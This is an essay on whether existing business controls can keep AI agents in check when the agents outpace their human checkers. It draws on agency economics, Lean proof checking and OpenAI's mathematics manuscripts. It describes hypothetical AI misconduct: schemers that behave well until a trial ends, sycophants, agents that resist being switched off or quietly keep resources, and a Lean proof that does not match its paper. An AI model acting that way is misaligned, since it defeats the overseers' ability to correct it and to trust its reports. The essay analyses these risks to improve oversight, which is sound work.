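It is also much easier to confirm a fault than to confirm that there are none. If a colleague says that a program crashes on February 29, a programmer can set the date and run it, but there is no comparable test for the claim that it never crashes. A checker who approves finished work usually has to confirm that there are no faults, which may be part of why AI reviewers did so poorly when researchers asked them to judge whole programs.

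The argument therefore seems right for work with a clear test of correctness, but doubtful for other work. A worker can sometimes make its work easier to check, however, for example by attaching the purchase order and delivery note to an invoice.

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language can be very hard to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an AI model's attempts at ten research-level problems, noted that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can do much of that review.

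### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks each proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow, by fixed rules, from the axioms and earlier results. This check requires no insight into the argument. Experts can examine the kernel because it is small, and they can run a proof through other checkers written independently. Lean's website mentions a public benchmark that compares such checkers.

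When a proof passes a proof checker such as Lean, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however capable or dishonest the author was. An author can try to cheat by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but both are easy to detect with a computer search.

Lean can't certify that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the factory wants proof that its payment software never pays a bill twice, and the agent writes this as "no invoice number appears twice among the payments". The agent may prove that statement correctly, but the software will still pay twice if a supplier sends the same bill under a new number. Someone who knows how suppliers behave has to read the statement and spot the problem.

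Mathematicians have the same difficulty. The organizers of a Google DeepMind collection of unsolved problems written in Lean plan to rely on "careful human review" to catch wrongly translated problems, with some help from an AI system, according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*. Reviewing a statement is much less work than checking a proof, since a statement may take up a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. With Lean, the reviewer doesn't need to understand the proof as well as the worker does, but still has to understand every definition in the statement.

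### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and they covered 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that figure in late November.

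If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no formal proof, so mathematicians have to check those arguments themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that some could contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that contained the invalid step.

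OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. The 17 changed manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because hardly anyone could have read the rest by then. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about results without Lean proofs.

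The 722 manuscripts are hard to check by hand because there are so many and some are difficult even for experts to understand. At one week per manuscript, one expert would need about 15 working years, and some manuscripts may take much longer than a week. Infobae describes a mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems, and another who said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

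Reports conflict on whether anyone independent has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because OpenAI consulted the group about how to publish the results, and nobody could have checked so many proofs that quickly. Later reports describe mathematicians examining individual papers, but none describes an independent check of the whole collection.

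The formal proofs also need some human checking, particularly of what they prove. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had come up with them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. Experts have often agreed on the statement of a famous problem long before anyone proves it. But if the model chose the question, wrote the formal statement and proved it, the person who reads the statement may be the only independent check on whether it expresses anything useful.

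The most detailed outside check so far was of an earlier proof. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared parts of the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they did not match.

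Lean can accept a proof of a theorem even when the original argument for it was wrong. In one example, GPT-6 Astra was asked to write in Lean a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the expression equals 1. GPT-6 Astra instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof.

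In one part of the Navier–Stokes paper, OpenAI claims an estimate that requires four extra derivatives of a function, roughly a measure of how smooth the function has to be. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so Lean verified a weaker claim. In another part, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the estimate and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues suggest this happens because an AI system that has to produce a valid Lean proof can keep revising until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the result still matches the paper.

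They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So someone who only wants to use the theorem can probably rely on the Lean proof, but building on the paper's intermediate results requires checking them separately. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out an expert checking a particular translation.

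Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, or whether the author behaved properly. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, all with formal proofs, some experts accused it of misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

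In Manheim and Homewood's terms, a Lean check is control if people wait for it before they rely on a result. OpenAI published many results without that check and promised to fix errors as they came up, which is oversight. That is tolerable in mathematics, where OpenAI could withdraw three papers with little harm, but it would be a poor way to release payments.

A factory can use formal proofs only where it can state precisely what correct work is. It could state precisely that payments must never exceed the amount owed, but not what would make advice to buy a competitor correct.

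### What each control needs

In the table, "yes" means that the control needs rough parity between worker and checker in that respect.

| Control | Comprehension | Volume | Response time | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and approval | Yes | Yes | No, if the work waits for approval | The reviewer looks carefully and can refuse |
| Sampling audit | Yes | No, for repeated faults | Yes, unless the harm is reversible | The worker can't predict or influence the sample |
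| Reconciliation with an independent record | No | Mostly no, if software does the matching | Yes, unless the harm is reversible | The worker can't alter the record |
| Access and spending limits | No, but the designer may need it | No | No | The designer foresaw the harmful action |
| Segregation of duties | Usually no | Yes, if a person handles every item | No, if the work waits for the second party | The parties don't fail or collude together |
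| Complaints from affected outsiders | No | Mostly no | Yes, unless the harm is reversible | Someone can see the harm and wants to report it |
| Mandatory leave | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the harm is reversible | The organization can manage without the worker for a while |
| Formal proof checking | For the statement, but not the proof | For the statements, but not the proofs | No, if people wait for the check | The formal statement says what people meant |

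## Whether the skeptics' reassurance depends on parity

Only some controls need a checker who can follow the work, so whether the skeptics' reassurance holds may depend on which controls they have in mind.

### Three versions of the argument

The economist Robin Hanson bases his version on the economics of *agency*, which studies what happens when an employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent") who knows things the employer doesn't. The worker can use this knowledge to earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra earnings *agency rents*. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson replied to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described AI systems gradually taking control from people by pursuing easily measured goals and seeking influence. Hanson objected that the large literature on agency "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic,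 all else equal." Economists usually model workers as perfectly rational, which in a sense makes them infinitely smart, yet the losses in these models are modest.

Hanson finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value and the employer loses 20% of it to shirking and self-dealing, which leaves $80,000. If an abler worker produces twice as much and the employer loses the same share, the employer keeps $160,000. The employer would be worse off with the abler worker only if the lost share rose above 60%, and Hanson thinks people who expect something like that should have to argue for it. He suspects that a twelve-year-old who inherits a fortune or a kingdom would do better with abler managers, not worse.

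Hanson was arguing against the prospect of a catastrophe for humanity. A factory could lose a lot of money to its AI agents without such a catastrophe, so his argument covers only part of what a company wants to know.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on engineering. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists many ways to control AI, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They also recommend "least privilege", giving a system access only to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them or that the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

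Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they think control is much more tractable if parity holds, meaning that AI systems "will not be meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance." They expect parity because people can use AI themselves, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. They accept that machines are faster, but think speed matters for few real tasks, and that people can build narrow automated tools for those tasks, as they have for nuclear reactors.

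Narayanan and Kapoor also make two falsifiable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI out-persuaded elite debaters doesn't settle the second, since participants lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it.

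In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the skeptics argue that society has already adapted to some superhuman tools. Programs that search software for security holes have long worked at a scale no person could match, and because anyone could use them, defenders used them to repair their own systems. The skeptics concede that the early years of internet attacks were painful and that many schools and hospitals are poorly defended now. But the essay is about outsiders misusing AI, and a bug-finding program is easier to supervise than many superhuman workers would be, because a programmer can often confirm a bug by making the software crash again.

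Dan Mountstephen makes a simpler, business version of the argument in *AI agents are acting like employees* (2026), a commentary in Fortune. He says companies already have the practices they need and should treat AI agents "in roughly the same way they treat human employees." Mountstephen is a senior executive at Okta, which sells software for managing who can log in to what, so his employer would profit if companies took this advice. He thinks the danger comes from how much authority companies give their agents rather than how intelligent they are. If so, parity hardly matters, because a company can limit an agent's authority without understanding its work.

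But Mountstephen also says that AI agents break the security model that companies built around people, because agents work continuously and move between systems in seconds. He recommends temporary credentials for each task, continuous monitoring and extra authorization for risky actions, a combination that few companies use to manage their clerks. These controls also do not ensure that a permitted action is correct. For example, an agent with permission to update the payroll can still enter the wrong salary.

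### What the economic models hold equal

Hanson's claim depends heavily on "all else equal". Suppose the factory pays a clerk to compare each invoice with the delivery note. Each comparison takes $2 worth of effort, and the manager can't see whether the clerk makes it, only whether the supplier later disputes the payment. If the clerk makes the comparison, 95% of payments go undisputed, and otherwise 75% do. A bonus of $10 for each undisputed payment is just enough to make the comparison worthwhile for the clerk, because it raises the expected bonus by 20% of $10, or $2. The clerk earns $9.50 on average for $2 of effort, which is an agency rent of $7.50.

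A genius in the same job would get the same $7.50, because the manager knows the clerk's only two options and set the bonus with both in mind. But if the clerk has a third option that the manager hasn't thought of, such as quietly settling every dispute from another account, the clerk can collect the full $10 with almost no effort. The bonus then rewards the clerk for hiding mistakes.

Most agency models exclude this possibility by assuming that the employer knows every action open to the worker. They also usually assume that the worker has more information than the employer, such as whether anyone looked at the delivery note, but that the two are equally rational. Hanson can be right that infinitely smart workers cause only modest losses in these models, because the employers are infinitely smart too. A company can therefore learn little from this result about a worker who is smarter than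 the employer.

In 2020, two AI safety researchers searched for models with a weaker employer and asked several specialists in contract theory for help. They found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the worker. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. The researchers also looked at models in which the employer is unaware of something the worker can do. In one, the worker can improve short-run results at the expense of later ones. The employer doesn't know this and loses money. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the model isn't evidence of how often employers are unaware of something important.

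Hanson replied that real employers are already unaware of many things, and that economists would have had good reason to build better models if the ones that ignore this failed to explain a large share of real agency problems. He thought critics should either show that unawareness about AI is different in kind or scale, or build the better models themselves. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

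This defense is reasonable for capability gaps of the size that companies already manage. It is weaker for larger gaps, as is the evidence from fraud records, because the workers whom economists and investigators have studied were mostly about as capable as their employers. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied set weak overseers against stronger opponents, but they have no contracts or wages, so they don't really supply the evidence that the economics lacks.

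Hanson also lists conditions that make agency problems harder, and capable AI agents probably make some of them worse. Agency problems are harder when more of the worker's information and actions are hidden, which is likely when the employer can't follow the work. They are also harder when workers can coordinate easily, as copies of one model may be able to. A third condition, that workers are unique, applies less to AI agents, which supports Hanson's view. A company can replace an AI agent with another copy or a competitor's product much more easily than it can replace an experienced clerk.

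Even modest rents could lead to a large loss later. Agency models measure what a worker takes from the job, but not what the worker does with it afterwards. An AI agent that quietly kept 1% of the computing power meant for the factory's accounts would cost the factory little at first, but it could use that computing power for something the factory would never have approved. This was closer to Christiano's scenario, which he did not think required unusually high rents.

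### A superior who approves without knowing

One well-known agency model does deal with an employer who can't judge the work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager who signs whatever the staff propose has formal authority but not real authority.

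In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some would lose so much money that a person who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

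E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of her investigation

The second term appears because she approves the proposal without understanding it. Her approval is rational, since she expects to gain αB from it and nothing from refusing.

Suppose the factory is choosing a new pumping system, the best choice would save it $100,000, and the subordinate always knows how the systems compare (e = 1). Before the cost of investigation, the factory can expect to save $100,000 × (E + (1 − E)·α).

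| Chance that the manager is informed (E) | Interests mostly agree (α = 0.9) | Interests half agree (α = 0.5) | Interests mostly differ (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $99,000 | $95,000 | $91,000 |
| 50% | $95,000 | $75,000 | $55,000 |
| 10% | $91,000 | $55,000 | $19,000 |
| 0% | $90,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

A well-informed manager gets most of the savings whatever the subordinate wants, and the difference between the best and worst subordinates is only $8,000. When the manager is never informed, the difference is $80,000, and the result depends entirely on how closely the subordinate's interests match the manager's.

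All three gaps in parity would move a manager down this table. Aghion and Tirole say that overload and urgent decisions shift real authority to the subordinate. A manager who finds the subject hard will also be informed less often.

They don't think this is always bad, because a subordinate who expects the manager to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Suppose the manager's chance of being informed falls from 50% to 40%, and the subordinate responds by raising his own from 50% to 90%. If their interests mostly agree (α = 0.9), the expected savings rise from $72,500 to $88,600. If their interests mostly differ (α = 0.1), the savings fall from $52,500 to $45,400. An AI agent probably doesn't need this encouragement to investigate, so the factory might lose control without gaining anything.

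The model also gives one reason an abler subordinate could be harder to supervise. The subordinate may have information that would make the superior's investigation easier. He gains by sharing it only if he would get more from the superior's favorite project than he expects from being left alone. Suppose her favorite gives him 70% of the benefit of his own. If he has a 50% chance of finding his own favorite, he wants her informed, but if his chance is 95%, he would rather she stayed ignorant. Aghion and Tirole treat this chance as a result of effort, so reading it as ability stretches their model. The model also assumes that the subordinate wants something for himself, which may not be true of an AI agent, and that the company can't simply demand the information.

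In the model, an informed subordinate never chooses a catastrophic option. Some projects do badly, but Aghion and Tirole assume that each party's favorite is worth something to the other, so blind approval is safe. Suppose instead that there is a small chance that the proposal will cost the factory $10 million. With α = 0.5, an uninformed manager expects to gain $50,000 if the disaster doesn't happen, so approving is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about one in 200. A manager who can't judge the proposal will also find it hard to tell whether that chance is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

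Aghion and Tirole consider harmful projects in two footnotes, and their remedies resemble controls that companies already use. If everyone knows in advance which project is harmful, the contract can rule it out, much as a payment limit rules out large payments. If only the subordinate knows, the superior can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves it isn't the harmful one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the superior can verify instantly and at no cost. A delivery note comes fairly close to that standard, but a forty-page tax analysis that the manager can't follow doesn't. This remedy can therefore fail just when the manager needs it, because he can't understand the subordinate's proof.

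### Hanson's heir and Cotra's child

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, also uses the example of a rich child but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask and can't see résumés or check references. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and some are "schemers" who want the company's wealth for themselves.

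Cotra considers three ways the child could choose. The child could ask applicants to explain their strategies, but doesn't know enough to tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. The child could pick the applicant who decides most like the child would, but a company run the way an eight-year-old would run it will probably fail. Or the child could let several applicants run the company for a while and keep whoever gets the best results, but a sycophant can make the results look good, and a schemer can behave well until the trial is over.

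Hanson asks whether more capable applicants are better on average, while Cotra asks whether the child can tell the applicants apart. Their views are compatible. Suppose an honest manager of ordinary ability increases the fortune by 10%, and an honest, highly capable one increases it by 20%. A dishonest manager of ordinary ability steals 20% before someone notices, and a dishonest, highly capable one takes everything. If the child's tests can't distinguish honest applicants from dishonest ones, the expected change in the fortune depends on the share of applicants who are dishonest.

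| Share of applicants who are dishonest | Ordinary ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | +7% | +8% |
| 2 in 10 | +4% | −4% |

Greater ability helps a little in the first row and does a lot of harm in the second. If courts and banks could limit even the able thief to 30%, the able applicants would be better in both rows, at +15% and +10%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well the child's surroundings protect the child. Hanson's heir presumably lives among other adults, laws and rival advisers, whereas Cotra removes most of these protections.

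Stuart Armstrong makes a related objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, a reply to Hanson. He points out that advisers have often deposed real child monarchs. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, for example, was ten when his main administrator removed him after 36 days on the throne. Armstrong argues that economists study agency where institutions are strong enough to punish the worst behavior, so Hanson assumes institutions will also be able to restrain AI.

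His examples show that an able adviser can ruin a weak ruler, but not that the ruler's weakness made this more likely. One commenter on Armstrong's reply noted that advisers have deposed adult rulers too. Testing the claim would require comparing how often advisers deposed children and adults, which nobody in the exchange had done.

Another, more practical answer to Armstrong is that people will stop using AI agents if they can't enforce their side of the bargain. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think a company won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone asked it to fetch them quickly would never be trusted with the important ones.

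That works well for a robot that steals openly but is less convincing for faults that nobody recognizes, and Cotra's third test fails for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI will also make it easier to detect. Elsewhere in their essay, they recognize a related difficulty when they compare self-driving cars with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, and the most careful company has done best. The harm from social media is much harder to trace, and neither the market nor regulators have done much to correct it. If an invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the error is more like a car crash, but if it misapplies a tax rule for years, the error is more like the harm from social media.

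Cotra presents the analogy as a source of intuition and says it isn't perfect. Real companies have many options that the child lacks, such as outside records and limits on what a new manager can do. She also notes that optimists and pessimists disagree about whether AI systems will have long-term goals and whether they will be willing to report one another. If advanced AI systems turn out not to have goals of their own, none of the applicants will be schemers. Sycophants are harder to dismiss, because Wen and colleagues have already found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

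### Incentives that work on people

Most controls on employees work partly as threats. The clerk who considers adding a cousin's bank account knows that a colleague may find it during the clerk's two weeks of leave, and that the factory would then call the police. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines whether the usual ways of managing human agents will work on AI agents, and finds problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement.

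An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money, so a bonus may have no effect on it. A developer could train an agent to value its own resources, but this would create a new conflict of interest. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because an AI agent may fail at an unfamiliar task through incompetence rather than disloyalty.

Penalties have the same weakness. An agent that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation has nothing for the company to take away. The company can still dismiss the agent by switching it off, but this may be expensive if the business depends on it, and Kolt mentions that some agents could resist.

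The skeptics' reassurance has a second weakness, which does not depend on parity. Many of the old controls worked partly by frightening people who were never caught, but an AI agent would be indifferent to prison even if it were much less capable than a clerk. A developer can retrain an AI agent directly, which no employer can do to a clerk, but somebody first has to know which behavior to correct.

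Monitoring depends on parity. Kolt cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that an employer chooses an agent for their specialized knowledge and so can never completely check their performance. AI agents add to this problem by working faster and at a larger scale.

Arrow's remark also gives the skeptics some support. People hire surgeons and structural engineers whose work they can't judge, and this mostly turns out well. But these clients usually rely on other surgeons and engineers, who license newcomers, testify in court and give second opinions. The clients don't need parity because others in the profession have it. If AI agents become better than everyone in a profession, their only equals will be other AI systems, which may make the same mistakes.

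Kolt also describes ways AI agents could be easier to supervise than people. Developers can make them keep detailed records, read their intermediate reasoning and run experiments on them that employees would not tolerate. The factory could give its agent a thousand test invoices overnight, then change one detail and run them all again. These are real advantages, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and a long record helps only if someone can interpret it.

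### The argument premise by premise

None of these skeptics sets out the whole argument. One version follows, in which "parity" covers comprehension, volume and response time.

| | Premise | Does it need parity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary controls have kept the damage from fallible and dishonest employees within bounds | No, but the record mostly concerns people about as capable as their checkers |
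| 2 | AI agents will be no harder to check than those employees | Yes, in all three respects |
| 3 | Someone will recognize a serious fault before it does too much harm | Yes for review and sampling, mostly no where an outside record or a complaint reveals the fault |
| 4 | An agent that performs well on trial will perform well in the job | Yes in comprehension, unless the results plainly show whether the work was right |
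| 5 | Rewards, penalties or retraining will keep agents in line | No for rewards and penalties, but retraining needs someone who can tell good work from bad |
| 6 | Two AI agents are no more likely than two employees to fail or collude together | No |
| 7 | The company can block the most damaging actions in advance | Not for the checker, but the designer has to foresee them or list everything the agent may do |
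| 8 | The company will withdraw an agent it can't control | Yes in comprehension, unless the loss of control is obvious |

The premises support two different conclusions. The first is that existing controls will suffice, so a company can put an AI agent in the clerk's job and change nothing else. This conclusion needs roughly the first six premises. The second is that redesigned controls can suffice. This one needs the seventh premise and a version of the third that relies on records, tests and complaints instead of a reviewer's understanding.

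The case for leaving controls unchanged looks weak. The second premise still holds in some places. The researchers who graded AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues understood the work better than the agents did. But at the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of changes skipped human review because of volume alone, even though engineers could probably have understood most of them. Even with perfect parity, the fifth premise would be doubtful because agents may not respond to threats, and the sixth because AI models often make the same mistakes.

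None of the three skeptical accounts clearly defends leaving controls unchanged. Mountstephen wants new credentials and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor say that existing financial controls and safety rules provide several layers of protection, but they also expect people to invent many new ways to control AI, and more and more jobs to involve mainly that work. Hanson comes closest, because he argues from agency relations in general, but he was discussing whether to expect a catastrophe and did not recommend particular controls. A company can still leave its controls unchanged without defending that choice, by giving an AI agent the clerk's login.

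The case for redesigned controls is much better and depends less on parity. Supplier lists, payment caps and independent bank statements don't require anyone to be as clever as the agent, as long as the agent can't alter them.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and expect people with AI assistance to keep up with AI in general. This still requires parity, but now the assistant has to match the agent. Like any other AI checker, the assistant may also share the agent's blind spots.

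Redesigned controls also protect the factory better against large losses than against bad judgment. A cap of $50,000 an hour works whether or not the agent understands tax law, but it doesn't make the tax return correct. If the agent recommends buying a competitor, the directors can refuse to let it sign anything, but the value of its advice still depends on its aims and competence, as it does near the bottom of Aghion and Tirole's table. Reserving such decisions for people who can still judge them would lose some of the benefit of a more capable worker.
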